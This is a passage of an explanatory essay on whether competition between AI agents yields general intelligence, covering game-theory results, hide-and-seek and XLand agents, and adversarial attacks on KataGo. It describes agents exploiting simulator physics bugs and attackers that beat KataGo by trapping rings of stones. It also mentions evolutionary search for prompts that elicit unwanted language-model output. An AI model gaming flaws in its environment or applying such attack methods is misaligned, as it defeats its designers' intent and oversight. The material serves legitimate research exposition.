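Some researchers hope that agents competing in simulated worlds will develop a much wider range of abilities. An agent rewarded only for gathering food might still learn physics, invent a language or form alliances, because each could help it get food before its rivals. The reward could then be simple, because competition with other agents would make these abilities useful. This is a conjecture, and it assumes that each adaptation makes the next challenge harder, when sometimes an adaptation only makes the challenge different.

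### Splitting a game into ratings and cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues study symmetric zero-sum games, in which both players have the same options. Let φ(v, w) be the margin by which agent v beats agent w on average, so that φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). They prove that any such game splits into two parts:

$$\varphi(v, w) = \big[f(v) - f(w)\big] + c(v, w)$$

The part in brackets is transitive. It gives each agent a rating f, its average margin against the whole population (itself included), and predicts each result from the difference in ratings. The remainder c is cyclic, meaning that each agent's gains against some opponents exactly cancel its losses against others.

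For example, suppose A beats both B and C by 3, and B beats C by 3. A's rating is (0 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2, B's is 0 and C's is −2.

| | Actual margin | Difference in ratings | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B against C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C against A | −3 | −4 | 1 |

Subtracting the ratings' predictions from the actual results leaves a cycle of size 1, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the actual results, A still beats C, but by 3 instead of the predicted 4. A cyclic part is therefore not always a problem for learning. In this population A beats everyone, so an agent that kept learning to beat its latest version could climb from C to B to A and stop there.

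The ratings also depend on who is in the population. If a second copy of C joins, A's average becomes 2.25 and B's 0.75, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.5 although neither agent has changed. An agent's rating may therefore rise only because the population has gained more opponents that it happens to beat.

### Changing for ever without improving

Rock-paper-scissors is entirely cyclic. Each move beats one other and loses to one other, so all three have a rating of zero. Suppose an agent trains by self-play and begins by always playing rock. It learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock to beat scissors. After 300 rounds of training it is playing rock again. A chart of its results against the previous version would show a win in every game, even though every version averages zero against an opponent who picks moves at random.

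A less obvious example is Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide some coins among several areas, and the player with more coins in an area wins it. With 10 coins and three areas, 5–5–0 beats 4–3–3 by winning the first two areas, 7–1–2 beats 5–5–0 by winning the first and last, and 4–3–3 beats 7–1–2 by winning the last two. An agent could spend a long time learning to allocate coins and still be cycling through these three divisions.

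Training against many earlier versions helps. If the rock-paper-scissors agent always trains against the full record of its past moves, countering only the latest one stops working, and the record approaches a third of each move. The solution is that mixture, and no single version in it plays well alone. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore propose judging whole populations of agents by comparing them when each side picks its best mixture of members. Adding a member never lowers a population's score, and a population containing rock, paper and scissors cannot lose on average.

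The researchers also tested a method that trains each agent in the population's equilibrium mixture against the agents it already beats or ties with. In rock-paper-scissors, training against the agents it loses to would make rock more like scissors and reduce the population's variety, even though that approach sounds more sensible. In Blotto and a related game, the new method outperformed three alternatives, of which ordinary self-play was usually the worst. Oddly, self-play slightly outperformed two of the more elaborate methods in Blotto when the researchers counted all the agents it had produced, not just the last.

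However, a population can become more varied without any of its agents becoming more broadly able. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if every agent has some weakness that no other agent shares, their method will keep finding these weaknesses and build up a large, growing population of specialists.

### Where the cycles are

Self-play often works, though it would hardly ever work if most games were like rock-paper-scissors. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes an explanation. It pictures a game as a spinning top, whose height represents skill and whose width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The few strategies at the bottom lose to almost everything. In the middle, players of similar skill have many different styles, each good against some of the others. Near the top there are fewer styles, and the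 stronger player usually wins.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games can have extremely long cycles of strategies at middling skill levels, where each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In Go, for example, players could use their opening stones to signal identity numbers to each other. Each player would then look up the pair in a shared table of winners and lose on purpose if the opponent is listed. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. Half a Go board allows at least 1,000 bits of signalling before the result is decided, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Even noughts and crosses allows a cycle of 47.

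Nobody plays like this, and an agent rewarded for winning has no reason to learn to lose on purpose. The proof shows that long cycles exist, but not that training will run into them. To gather evidence on this, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 computer players for each of a range of games, varying how far ahead the players searched and including some that tried to lose. The spinning-top shape appeared in all the real-world games they examined, but not in Blotto, where the strongest play needs an ever larger mixture of strategies.

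They then simulated learning with populations of different sizes. Starting from the weakest players, they repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest available player that could beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies. Above a critical size, which varied by game, almost all populations reached the best strategies. No population was large enough to do so in an artificial game that was purely cyclic, while a single agent was enough in a purely transitive one.

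Records of human play have a similar shape. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, analysed data from over a billion online games and found that cycles were most common at middling ratings. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. The peak for chess falls between ratings of 1300 and 1700, where most players are, and Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles hold players back. They may be right, but chess sites usually start new players at a fixed rating near the middle of the scale, so we would expect many players there anyway.

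The spinning top also makes it harder to say how much competition contributes. A program that begins by imitating human experts, or that searches many moves ahead, starts at a high level of skill, where there are fewer cycles to get stuck in. Czarnecki and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the more knowledge designers build in, the less complex the later competition needs to be. When such a program succeeds, some of its ability comes from the imitation or search.

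### What happens at equilibrium

An agent that escapes the cycles can still stop improving. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain more reward by changing strategy alone. Leibo and colleagues expect competition to settle at an equilibrium in games with few strategies. The players' ability at that point depends on how much the equilibrium strategies require, which can be very little.

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is played with a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player can check (bet nothing) or bet one chip. If the first player checks, the second player has the same choice. After a bet, the other player either folds, giving up the pot, or calls by matching the bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. In the solution below, α can be any number from 0 to 1/3.

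| Card | First player's opening | First player, facing a bet after checking | Second player, facing a bet | Second player, after a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bet with probability α | Fold | Fold | Bet with probability 1/3 |
| Queen | Check | Call with probability α + 1/3 | Call with probability 1/3 | Check |
| King | Bet with probability 3α | Call | Call | Bet |

*Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) notes that there are no other equilibria. The probabilities leave the opponent with nothing to exploit. For example, a first player who holds the jack and checks loses one chip whatever happens. A bluff loses two chips if the second player has the king. If the second player has the queen and calls with probability q, the bluff gains 1 − 3q on average. The two cases are equally likely, so bluffing averages (−1 − 3q)/2, which equals −1, the same as checking,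 when q is 1/3. The first player should always bluff with the jack if the second player calls with the queen less often than that, and never if the second player calls more often.

The first player bets three times as often with the king as with the jack for a similar reason. If the second player holds the queen and faces a bet, the chance that it is a bluff is then one in four. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two otherwise, an average loss of one chip, which is the same as folding.

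Taking α = 0, so that the first player always checks, the average results for the first player are:

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

The six deals are equally likely and the results add up to −1/3, so the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. The other values of α give the same result. If both players play perfectly, the one who goes first will keep losing at this average rate however long they play.

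Kuhn poker is a counterexample to the claim that competition inevitably produces general intelligence. It has hidden information, bluffing and an opponent who punishes every mistake, yet a small table can hold a perfect strategy. Once an agent has learned that strategy, more training gives it no reason to learn anything else. Anyone who claims that competition produces general intelligence therefore has to specify which games they mean.

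Kuhn designed his game to be easy to analyse, but more popular games can also limit how much a player can improve. In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta introduced Cepheus, a program for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect counter-strategy would win less than 0.001 big blinds per hand from Cepheus on average (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Playing against better opponents could therefore improve Cepheus very little, and it has learned only to play poker.

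An agent has more to learn when its opponents make mistakes. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker agent that remembers earlier hands against the same opponent and looks for weaknesses. Exploiting those weaknesses requires learning about the opponent, which playing the equilibrium strategy does not. Against the weak players it had trained with, the agent won about 0.38 big blinds per hand at Kuhn poker, while a similar agent trained only against a league of its own past versions won about 0.03. Against weak players it had not met before, its average winnings at Kuhn poker hardly rose during training, although Murgoci and colleagues report steady progress when they measure each result against the most that could be won from that opponent. The weak players followed fixed strategies, so they never corrected their mistakes.

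### What would make the ceiling high?

A complicated game may still have a low ceiling on ability. Balduzzi and colleagues mention games in which either player can always force a tie. An example would be Go with an added button that ends the game as a draw. All the old strategies are still available, but a player who presses the button on the first move can't lose, and it is an equilibrium for both players to do this. The ceiling can be high only if no simple strategy is safe against every opponent.

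Go without the button seems to meet this condition. Leibo and colleagues observe that self-play seems to keep producing new ideas in games with a huge number of possible strategies, such as Go and chess. But those ideas are all about where to put pieces. An opponent can make a task harder only by using what the environment contains, and a Go board contains nothing that would reward learning to read or to repair an engine. The environment also has to offer a wide range of useful things to discover, so people still have to do much of the design work that competition was supposed to save.

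The environment should probably also keep changing. In a fixed environment, agents with enough practice can rely on routines that work only there. If the terrain, tools and rules vary, agents benefit less from such routines and more from learning quickly. A population also needs some record of old strategies, because an agent that forgets how to beat its ancestors can lose to them again. Leibo and colleagues suggest that autocurricula might not produce challenges varied enough to replace hand-built environments.

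Competition can still raise ability a long way if the environment is rich enough, but nobody has a formula for how rich it must be. The population sizes in the work by Czarnecki and colleagues don't help with planning, because working out the required size means searching the whole game, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly.

### When players have something to gain together

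The theorems about ratings and spinning tops cover two-player zero-sum games. Most real situations are general-sum, and there the pressure can stop at a worse outcome. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, as with the different values of α in Kuhn poker. In a general-sum game, some equilibria can be better than others for everyone, and players can get stuck in a bad one. For example, when both fishing fleets break the quota, each gets 1 instead of 3, and if they train further for the highest individual payoff, both will keep breaking it.

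Leibo and colleagues think that problems of this kind can also extend an autocurriculum. In their account, groups escape these problems by creating institutions, such as rules with penalties. Suppose the harbour fined each quota-breaker 3. If one fleet kept the quota, the other would get 2 by overfishing and 3 by keeping it too. If both overfished, each would get −2, and a fleet that switched to keeping the quota would get 0. Each fleet would then do best by keeping the quota, whatever the other did.

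But someone has to pay for the patrol boat. If it costs 1, the fleet that pays ends up with 2 and the other with 3, so each would like the other to pay. The fleets could make a rule about sharing the cost, but somebody would then have to enforce it. Leibo and colleagues argue that solving one dilemma tends to produce another, and that the problems can grow in scope and complexity. They list the formal version of this idea as an open question. The fleets might also agree to split the cost without creating another problem.

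General-sum games also give agents a use for language. In a two-player zero-sum game, anything that helps one player hurts the other, so a rational player has no reason to trust what the opponent says. But fishing fleets that want to avoid ruining a shared bay have a reason to tell each other where the fish are breeding. Competition between teams combines both pressures, because teammates gain by sharing information and the rival team keeps the task difficult. Games that mix cooperation and competition are therefore more promising than purely competitive ones as a source of broad ability, although agents won't necessarily learn to use language in training just because it would be useful.

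### Did social life make animals intelligent?

The social-intelligence hypothesis holds that animals evolved intelligence largely to deal with one another. In Nicholas Humphrey's 1976 version, as Leibo and colleagues summarise it, early humans had to manipulate others in their group to rise in its hierarchy, and as their companions got cleverer, they had to become cleverer still. On this account, the contest stopped when anatomy prevented brains from growing larger. If Humphrey was right, competition has already raised intelligence in animals, as its advocates hope it will in AI.

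The main alternative explanation is ecological. Food can be hard to find, its location can be hard to remember, and getting into a nut takes skill even without rivals. Fruit-eating primates tend to have larger brains for their size than leaf-eating ones, which fits this explanation because ripe fruit is scattered and doesn't last. But fruit also supplies more energy than leaves, so it may simply provide the energy a large brain needs. Comparing species can't easily separate the social and ecological explanations, because diet affects how animals live together and brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence.

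The hypothesis also has to explain why so few social animals became as intelligent as humans. Baboons and wolves live with rivals and allies, and they have done so for a very long time. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that nothing about autocurricula is special to humans. They suggest that people differ in having a long cultural memory, which stops a group from learning and forgetting the same things in cycles. They describe two feedback loops that might have built on it:

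- Competition for resources leads people to invent things. Others copy the inventions, the population grows, and competition increases. A larger population is also less likely to lose a skill when one expert dies.
- Groups punish aggressive members, and over generations people become more tolerant of strangers. This makes it easier to communicate, perhaps eventually through language, and better communication makes it easier to agree on whom to punish.

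Competition drives the first loop, but that loop also needs people to copy each other accurately. The second loop depends on cooperation at least as much as on rivalry. Both are plausible accounts of human history, but not established ones.

If culture made the difference, an AI population would need an equivalent, such as a shared archive of discoveries that new agents can learn from. A language model trained on human writing starts with one. Agents that begin with random behaviour would have to build their own, which could be slow, since anatomically modern humans lived for most of their history without writing or farming.

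## What did agents trained by competition learn, and did it transfer?

Between 2017 and 2023, researchers trained several agents in simulated 3D worlds. The agents started with random behaviour and learned nothing from human writing. Competition led some of them to surprisingly inventive behaviour, but their skills mostly worked only in the game they had practised. Agents developed broader abilities when designers gave them a huge variety of tasks, and one did so without any opponents.

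### Wrestling and penalty kicks

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues built four two-player games for two kinds of simulated body, a humanoid with 17 powered joints and a four-legged "ant" with eight. In Run to Goal, two agents face each other and race to opposite ends of the arena. You Shall Not Pass is similar, except that one agent only has to block the other. In Sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or out of the ring. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out.

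A win is generally worth 1,000 points and a loss costs 1,000. But a humanoid that moves its joints at random falls over, so it would hardly ever win and would have almost nothing to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore started with a reward for basics such as standing up and moving towards the goal, and gradually replaced it with the result of the match. The reward at step t was

$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1 - \alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t = T]\,R$$

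where s_t is the reward for the basics, R is the reward for the result, and the symbol 𝟙[t = T] equals 1 on the last step and 0 before it. The weight α_t fell steadily to zero during the first 10–15% of a typical run, and after that only the reward for the match remained. In most of the games this took 500 rounds of 409,600 steps each, which implies a full run of roughly 1.4 to 2 billion steps.

In the game You Shall Not Pass, the blocker learned to raise its arms and the runner learned to duck. Sumo wrestlers learned to butt with their heads, and one learned to step aside at the edge of the ring when its opponent charged. Penalty takers learned to feint left and right before shooting. None of these moves was specifically rewarded. Agents that were rewarded for basics such as standing throughout training played worse. Their wrestlers just stood up and moved to the middle of the ring, and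 their kickers carried the ball towards the goal, which was easy to stop. Once the agents could stand, rewarding the result taught them more than continuing to reward the basics.

The choice of opponents also mattered. In humanoid Sumo, an agent that trained only against the latest version of its opponent won 25% of its matches against agents trained in other ways. An agent that trained against versions from the more recent half of training won 63%. Agents that trained for very long could learn to beat their usual opponents but do badly against unfamiliar ones. Training three humanoids together and mixing their opponents reduced this problem, but doing the same with ant-shaped agents made little difference.

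To test transfer, Bansal and colleagues put a humanoid wrestler in an empty arena and hit it with gusts of wind, which it had never experienced. They compared it with a humanoid that had trained alone, learning to walk. At the weakest force, the wrestler lasted an average of 372 out of a possible 500 steps before it fell or left the ring, and the walker lasted 179. At the strongest force, the wrestler lasted 123 steps and the walker 95.

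The wrestler had learned something useful outside sumo, but the new task was very similar, since sumo is largely practice at staying upright while being pushed. The wrestler also only had to stand in the gusts, whereas the walker was hit by them as it walked.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues gave the competitors objects to use. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers play in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. An agent can drag an object or lock it in place, and only its own team can unlock it. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of the game, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider gets 1 point per step if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite score. Agents also lose points for straying too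 far from the arena, but they get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

Six strategies appeared, each in response to the one before:

| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From early on | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders lock boxes together to make a fort |
| 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
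| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort |
| Later still | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The seekers needed about 90 billion steps, at 240 steps per game, to discover box riding. Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps. Box riding works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground, so an agent that grips the box it is standing on moves the box too. Hiders also found a way to flee the arena while shielding themselves with boxes, and agents exploited other inaccuracies in the physics.

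Box riding is a good example of a solution that no person supplied, but it would not work under normal physics. Competition rewarded the seekers for learning how their simulator worked, even where it differed from the real world.

Baker and colleagues think the game is unlikely to produce more than six stages of strategy without new features. With randomly placed walls, all six stages appeared even when there was one agent on each side and the boxes never varied in number or shape. Without the walls, larger teams reached four stages and one-on-one games reached only two. Every version had the same kind of competition, so the walls made a large difference to how many stages appeared.

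Baker and colleagues then tested the agents on five new tasks, which kept the same bodies and kinds of object. The agents could continue learning in four of them, but in the fifth, a counting task, the researchers froze the agent's network and trained only a small add-on to read out the answer. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that had no earlier training and with "curious" agents, which had earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations.

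| Test | Task | How hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes go behind walls and work out how many went each way | Slightly worse than curious agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Discover the right order for locking four boxes | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
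| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as untrained agents, but slightly slower to learn |

Building shelters in a vast number of games gave the hiders no advantage when they had to build one around a cylinder, which is the strongest evidence against transfer. Agents saved at the first of six stages, before they had learned to use any tools, did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later stages. Memory for places did improve, and sixth-stage agents scored 20% higher on lock-and-return than first-stage ones. First-stage agents did extremely well at counting, but later ones lost the ability.

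Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents could reuse some of what they had learned about perceiving the world, but not their skills, because these were too entangled with the rest of the network. If so, a better method of retraining might have shown more transfer. But in these tests, six rounds of invention produced small gains on three closely related tasks.

### A world with many games

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) tried to train agents directly on a wide range of tasks. Their system, XLand, generates 3D worlds and games for up to three players. A player's goal is a combination of simple conditions, such as "hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one". Each player sees the world in first person and knows its own goal but not the other players' goals. It earns 1 point for each step on which its goal is met,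 for up to 900 steps, or two minutes.

XLand can generate more than 10^16 floor plans on a nine-by-nine grid and more than 10^37 different two-player games. The games range from direct contests to full cooperation, with many in between. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent from the one before. An automatic filter kept removing tasks that were too easy or too hard for the current agent. The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games. Agents processed about 50,000 steps a second, so a run of 20 billion steps, the length used in some comparisons, would take four to five days.

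The final agent scored at least one point out of a possible 900 in 95% of the main test's 11,746 unfamiliar tasks. The researchers found that a person could not have solved the rest either. Some, for example, required the agent to make an uncooperative opponent pick something up. A more demanding measure compares the agent with the best mixture of other trained agents. Its median score was 112% of that benchmark, and it reached at least 82% in nine-tenths of the games. On 42 hand-designed tasks, it averaged 585 points, at least 65% of the maximum.

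Those 42 tasks included versions of capture the flag and hide-and-seek, neither of which the agent had trained on. It improved at hiding and seeking during training, probably because other games had similar goals, such as keeping an opponent in view. Another task was a version of the game of Chicken, in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. Two copies of the agent cooperated more as training went on, but the agent tended to dominate when it played earlier, weaker versions of itself.

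The agent's problem-solving was less impressive than the scores suggest. In one world, it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, which could never happen in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then used a gadget to freeze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say the throwing might have been a search for a hidden ramp, or just a habit of disturbing things when stuck. Another puzzle required a black cube and a yellow cube each to be near a purple one, but not near each other. The solution is a row with purple in the middle, which the agent stumbled on after shuffling the cubes for most of a minute.

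The agent also missed a simple counter-strategy in a game modelled on rock-paper-scissors. Its opponent always went for the yellow sphere, so holding the purple one would have won. The agent never deliberately chose purple. It stole the yellow sphere instead, which worked but did not require understanding which colour beats which.

### Learning a new task in minutes

The XLand agent relied mainly on abilities it already had when it met a new task. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an agent called AdA to learn during the test. They added rules that change objects. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. Some rules are hidden, and the agent has to discover them by experiment.

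AdA gets several attempts at each task. Its network's weights stay fixed, but it remembers what happened in earlier attempts. Training rewarded it only when it met the goal, so it did better if it used its early attempts to find out how the task worked. The main version trained without opponents or partners. Its tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. It trained for 100 billion steps, equivalent to more than 400 years of continuous play at 7.5 actions a second. For the first 4 billion steps it also imitated a smaller agent that had learned from scratch.

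AdA improved with extra attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks generated in the same way. Bauer and colleagues also compared it with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved with practice, and AdA improved at least as quickly as people on most of the tasks. Their scores are harder to compare, because the human players reported a lag in the controls.

This is the quick learning that Chollet wants to measure, although AdA had already had centuries of practice in the same family of worlds. The people had a lifetime of experience, but little of it was with worlds like these.

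AdA failed at a few tasks that people could solve. In one called Spacer Tool, the player has to use one object to move another, which almost never comes up in XLand. In early experiments, human demonstrations helped AdA with some tasks but could not make up for such gaps in its training. AdA adapted quickly to new combinations of familiar elements, but much less well to a kind of problem its training had left out.

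Bauer and colleagues trained another version of the agent on a mixture of solo tasks and cooperative tasks for two players. Given a few attempts at a new cooperative task, two copies of this agent with a shared goal and no rivals learned to divide the work. For instance, they could pass objects over a wall.

### Did the breadth come from competition or variety?

AdA is the best evidence that competition is not necessary for this amount of breadth. Its main version never encountered another agent, yet it could learn a wide range of new tasks. The hide-and-seek agents competed for billions of steps in a single game, but this helped them little in other tasks. Task variety also helped when other things stayed the same. When Bauer and colleagues increased the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion, agents of the same size did better on new tasks, and the larger of the two networks tested benefited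 more.

The choice of tasks mattered as well as their number. AdA learned much less when it practised tasks at random than when a program selected ones near the limit of its ability. In XLand, removing the filter that excluded tasks that were too easy or too hard cut performance by about 65%, measured by the score the agent reached in nine-tenths of the games. In self-play, a well-matched opponent keeps the difficulty suitable, but these methods can do that without an opponent.

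There is also some evidence in favour of competition. In later generations of XLand, the filter selected more competitive games and stronger opponents, although nobody had programmed it to do so. The final agent also had its biggest lead over the benchmark in competitive games. This might mean that the agent learned the most from competition, or that the agents used to set the benchmark were poor at those games. Stooke and colleagues removed several parts of their method to see what each contributed, but competition was not one of them.

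The experiments also differ in their networks, learning methods and tests, so comparing them can only give a rough answer. A better experiment would train two groups of agents in the same varied worlds for the same number of steps, one with opponents that kept learning and the other with no opponents. Both groups would then take the same tests, including solo tasks that neither had seen. If the first group did better on the solo tasks, competition would have improved transfer beyond what variety alone achieved.

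People supplied much of what made the XLand agents able to play many games. They chose the shapes, gadgets and conditions from which XLand builds its games. They also designed the agent's network to handle goals with several alternatives, and replacing it with a simpler one reduced performance by roughly another 30%. All the tests of new tasks also took place in XLand, so the results support a claim of generality only across one large family of games, which is well short of general intelligence.

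### After AdA

Later work has tried to choose opponents and environments together. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, a method for two-player zero-sum games. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a collection of environments in which the learner has high regret, meaning that it does much worse than it could. Selecting the hardest opponent and the hardest environment separately can miss the hardest pair, because an opponent that is easy to beat in an open arena may be hard to beat in a maze. Samvelyan trained agents with MAESTRO on laser tag and car racing, then tested them on arenas and Formula 1 tracks they had not seen. This varies the setting much more than ordinary self-play does, but each agent still learns only one game.

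The same thesis then uses evolutionary search to find prompts that make language models produce unwanted output. The leading general-purpose AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are also language models, pretrained on human writing. If an agent built on one of them does well in an unfamiliar game, that may be because its training text described similar games.

Training from scratch could achieve more than AdA did. AdA's main version had 353 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), and its results improved with larger networks, longer memory and more tasks. But Bauer and colleagues found that simple worlds can limit how much a larger network helps, so making good use of more computing power would probably require richer worlds. They suggest that adding other agents could be one way to make worlds richer.

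## How does skill at strategy differ from general intelligence?

In AI systems, skill at a difficult game is often found without general intelligence, and the reverse is also true, although people who play Go brilliantly are usually clever in other ways too. The best Go programs can beat any professional but can't do anything else. Language models can play games they have never practised, though they sometimes make elementary mistakes.

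### Four ways to tell them apart

Suppose a fishing captain has out-earned every rival in the bay for twenty years. She clearly has strategic competence, but her record doesn't reveal how well she would cope with a change. Four kinds of change would help to find out:

- New rules: the harbour authority replaces the catch quota with a limit on days at sea. A captain who understands why her methods worked can adapt them, but one who has only learned a routine can't.
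- Unfamiliar opponents: a newcomer fishes in a way so odd that none of her old rivals ever tried it.
- Few trials: she has one season to adjust instead of twenty years.
- Tasks that are not games: she has to repair an engine or teach an apprentice.

She could fail all four tests and still be the best in the bay under the old conditions. One early failure means little, because people also lose the first time they play a new game. How quickly a player improves matters more. What the tests show also depends on what the agent has practised. Capture the flag was new to the XLand agent, but it was made of familiar parts. It is harder to know what counts as new for language models, because their training text covers so much.

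### One method, several players

AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) with a single learning method. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses these to search through likely moves and replies, and plays the move the search ranks highest. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities better match the search's results and its estimates better match who actually won. A better network makes the next search better, and the process repeats over a huge number of games against itself.

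This process isn't specific to Go, so it also worked for chess and shogi. But AlphaZero's developers trained a separate network for each game. The Go network can only output Go moves, so it cannot play chess. The learning method is therefore much more general than any of the players it produces.

The method requires training from scratch whenever the rules change, and it learns slowly. KataGo, an open-source Go program, uses a similar but far more efficient method. Even so, by 2022 its training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days, or over 40 years, on a single V100, a graphics chip common in AI research.

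### Losing to a player that amateurs can beat

The Go program KataGo is superhuman against ordinary opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to beat the program through repeated games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it could not see the network's weights.

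A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. It left stray stones in KataGo's territory, which stopped that territory from counting under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the corrected version, found a better trick. It lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones around a group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often falls only one move before it loses the ring. More searching helps KataGo, but not enough to stop the attack. The table gives results against the original KataGo, without the passing correction.

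| KataGo's search per move (visits to positions) | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move, and 10 million visits would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Yet the attacking program loses to human amateurs.

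People can copy the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost unbeatable. Other players have since used the same attack on several other strong Go programs.

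The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, so the results form a cycle. This is surprising if real games have few cycles near the top, as Czarnecki and colleagues proposed. The computer players they tested differed mainly in how far they searched and whether they tried to win, so their experiments would probably have missed a player that specialised in beating one opponent.

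### Can a Go program learn to defend itself?

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. The original attacker then won none of its 50 games against an updated version of KataGo using little search. But after the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 visits of search per move.

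In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence after KataGo had practised more ring positions, and tried two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns improving for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the original type caused the weakness.

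| Defence | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, up to May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. For example, the attacker that had won 81% of games won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions. But the two defences that relied on practice worked much better against attacks they had already faced than against new ones. Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness either, and most of the new attacks still used rings. One attacker instead got a late-2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, then used the rule against repeating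 a position to stop KataGo from recapturing. It won 91% of games at 512 visits.

A system can be exploitable without being narrow. People fall for card tricks, and few of us would do well against someone who could practise on a frozen copy of us for years. Comparing KataGo with human beginners gives better evidence of narrowness. Tseng and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the ring attack, and that small changes in the ring's shape make little difference to a person. KataGo had many examples to learn from and still didn't learn a rule that covered them all. Even in Go, it failed the tests of handling unfamiliar opponents and learning from few trials.

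Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. An opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way may never attack a ring, so neither side learns that rings are dangerous. If they are right, competition can leave agents with large gaps in skill even at the game they compete in. Training against more varied opponents might close the gaps, but Tseng and colleagues did not test this.

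### Language models and the prisoner's dilemma

A language model can at least attempt a new game as soon as someone describes it. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This is the usual name for the fishing fleets' quota game, with the same payoffs, where cooperating means keeping the quota and defecting means breaking it.

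Most of the tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten hand-written strategies and two language models. One of the strategies was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Every player played all the others. The tournaments had five phases, and between phases, strategies that scored above average tended to gain copies at the expense of weaker ones. The researchers told the models the payoffs and the probability p that the match would end after each round, and asked them to maximise their total score.

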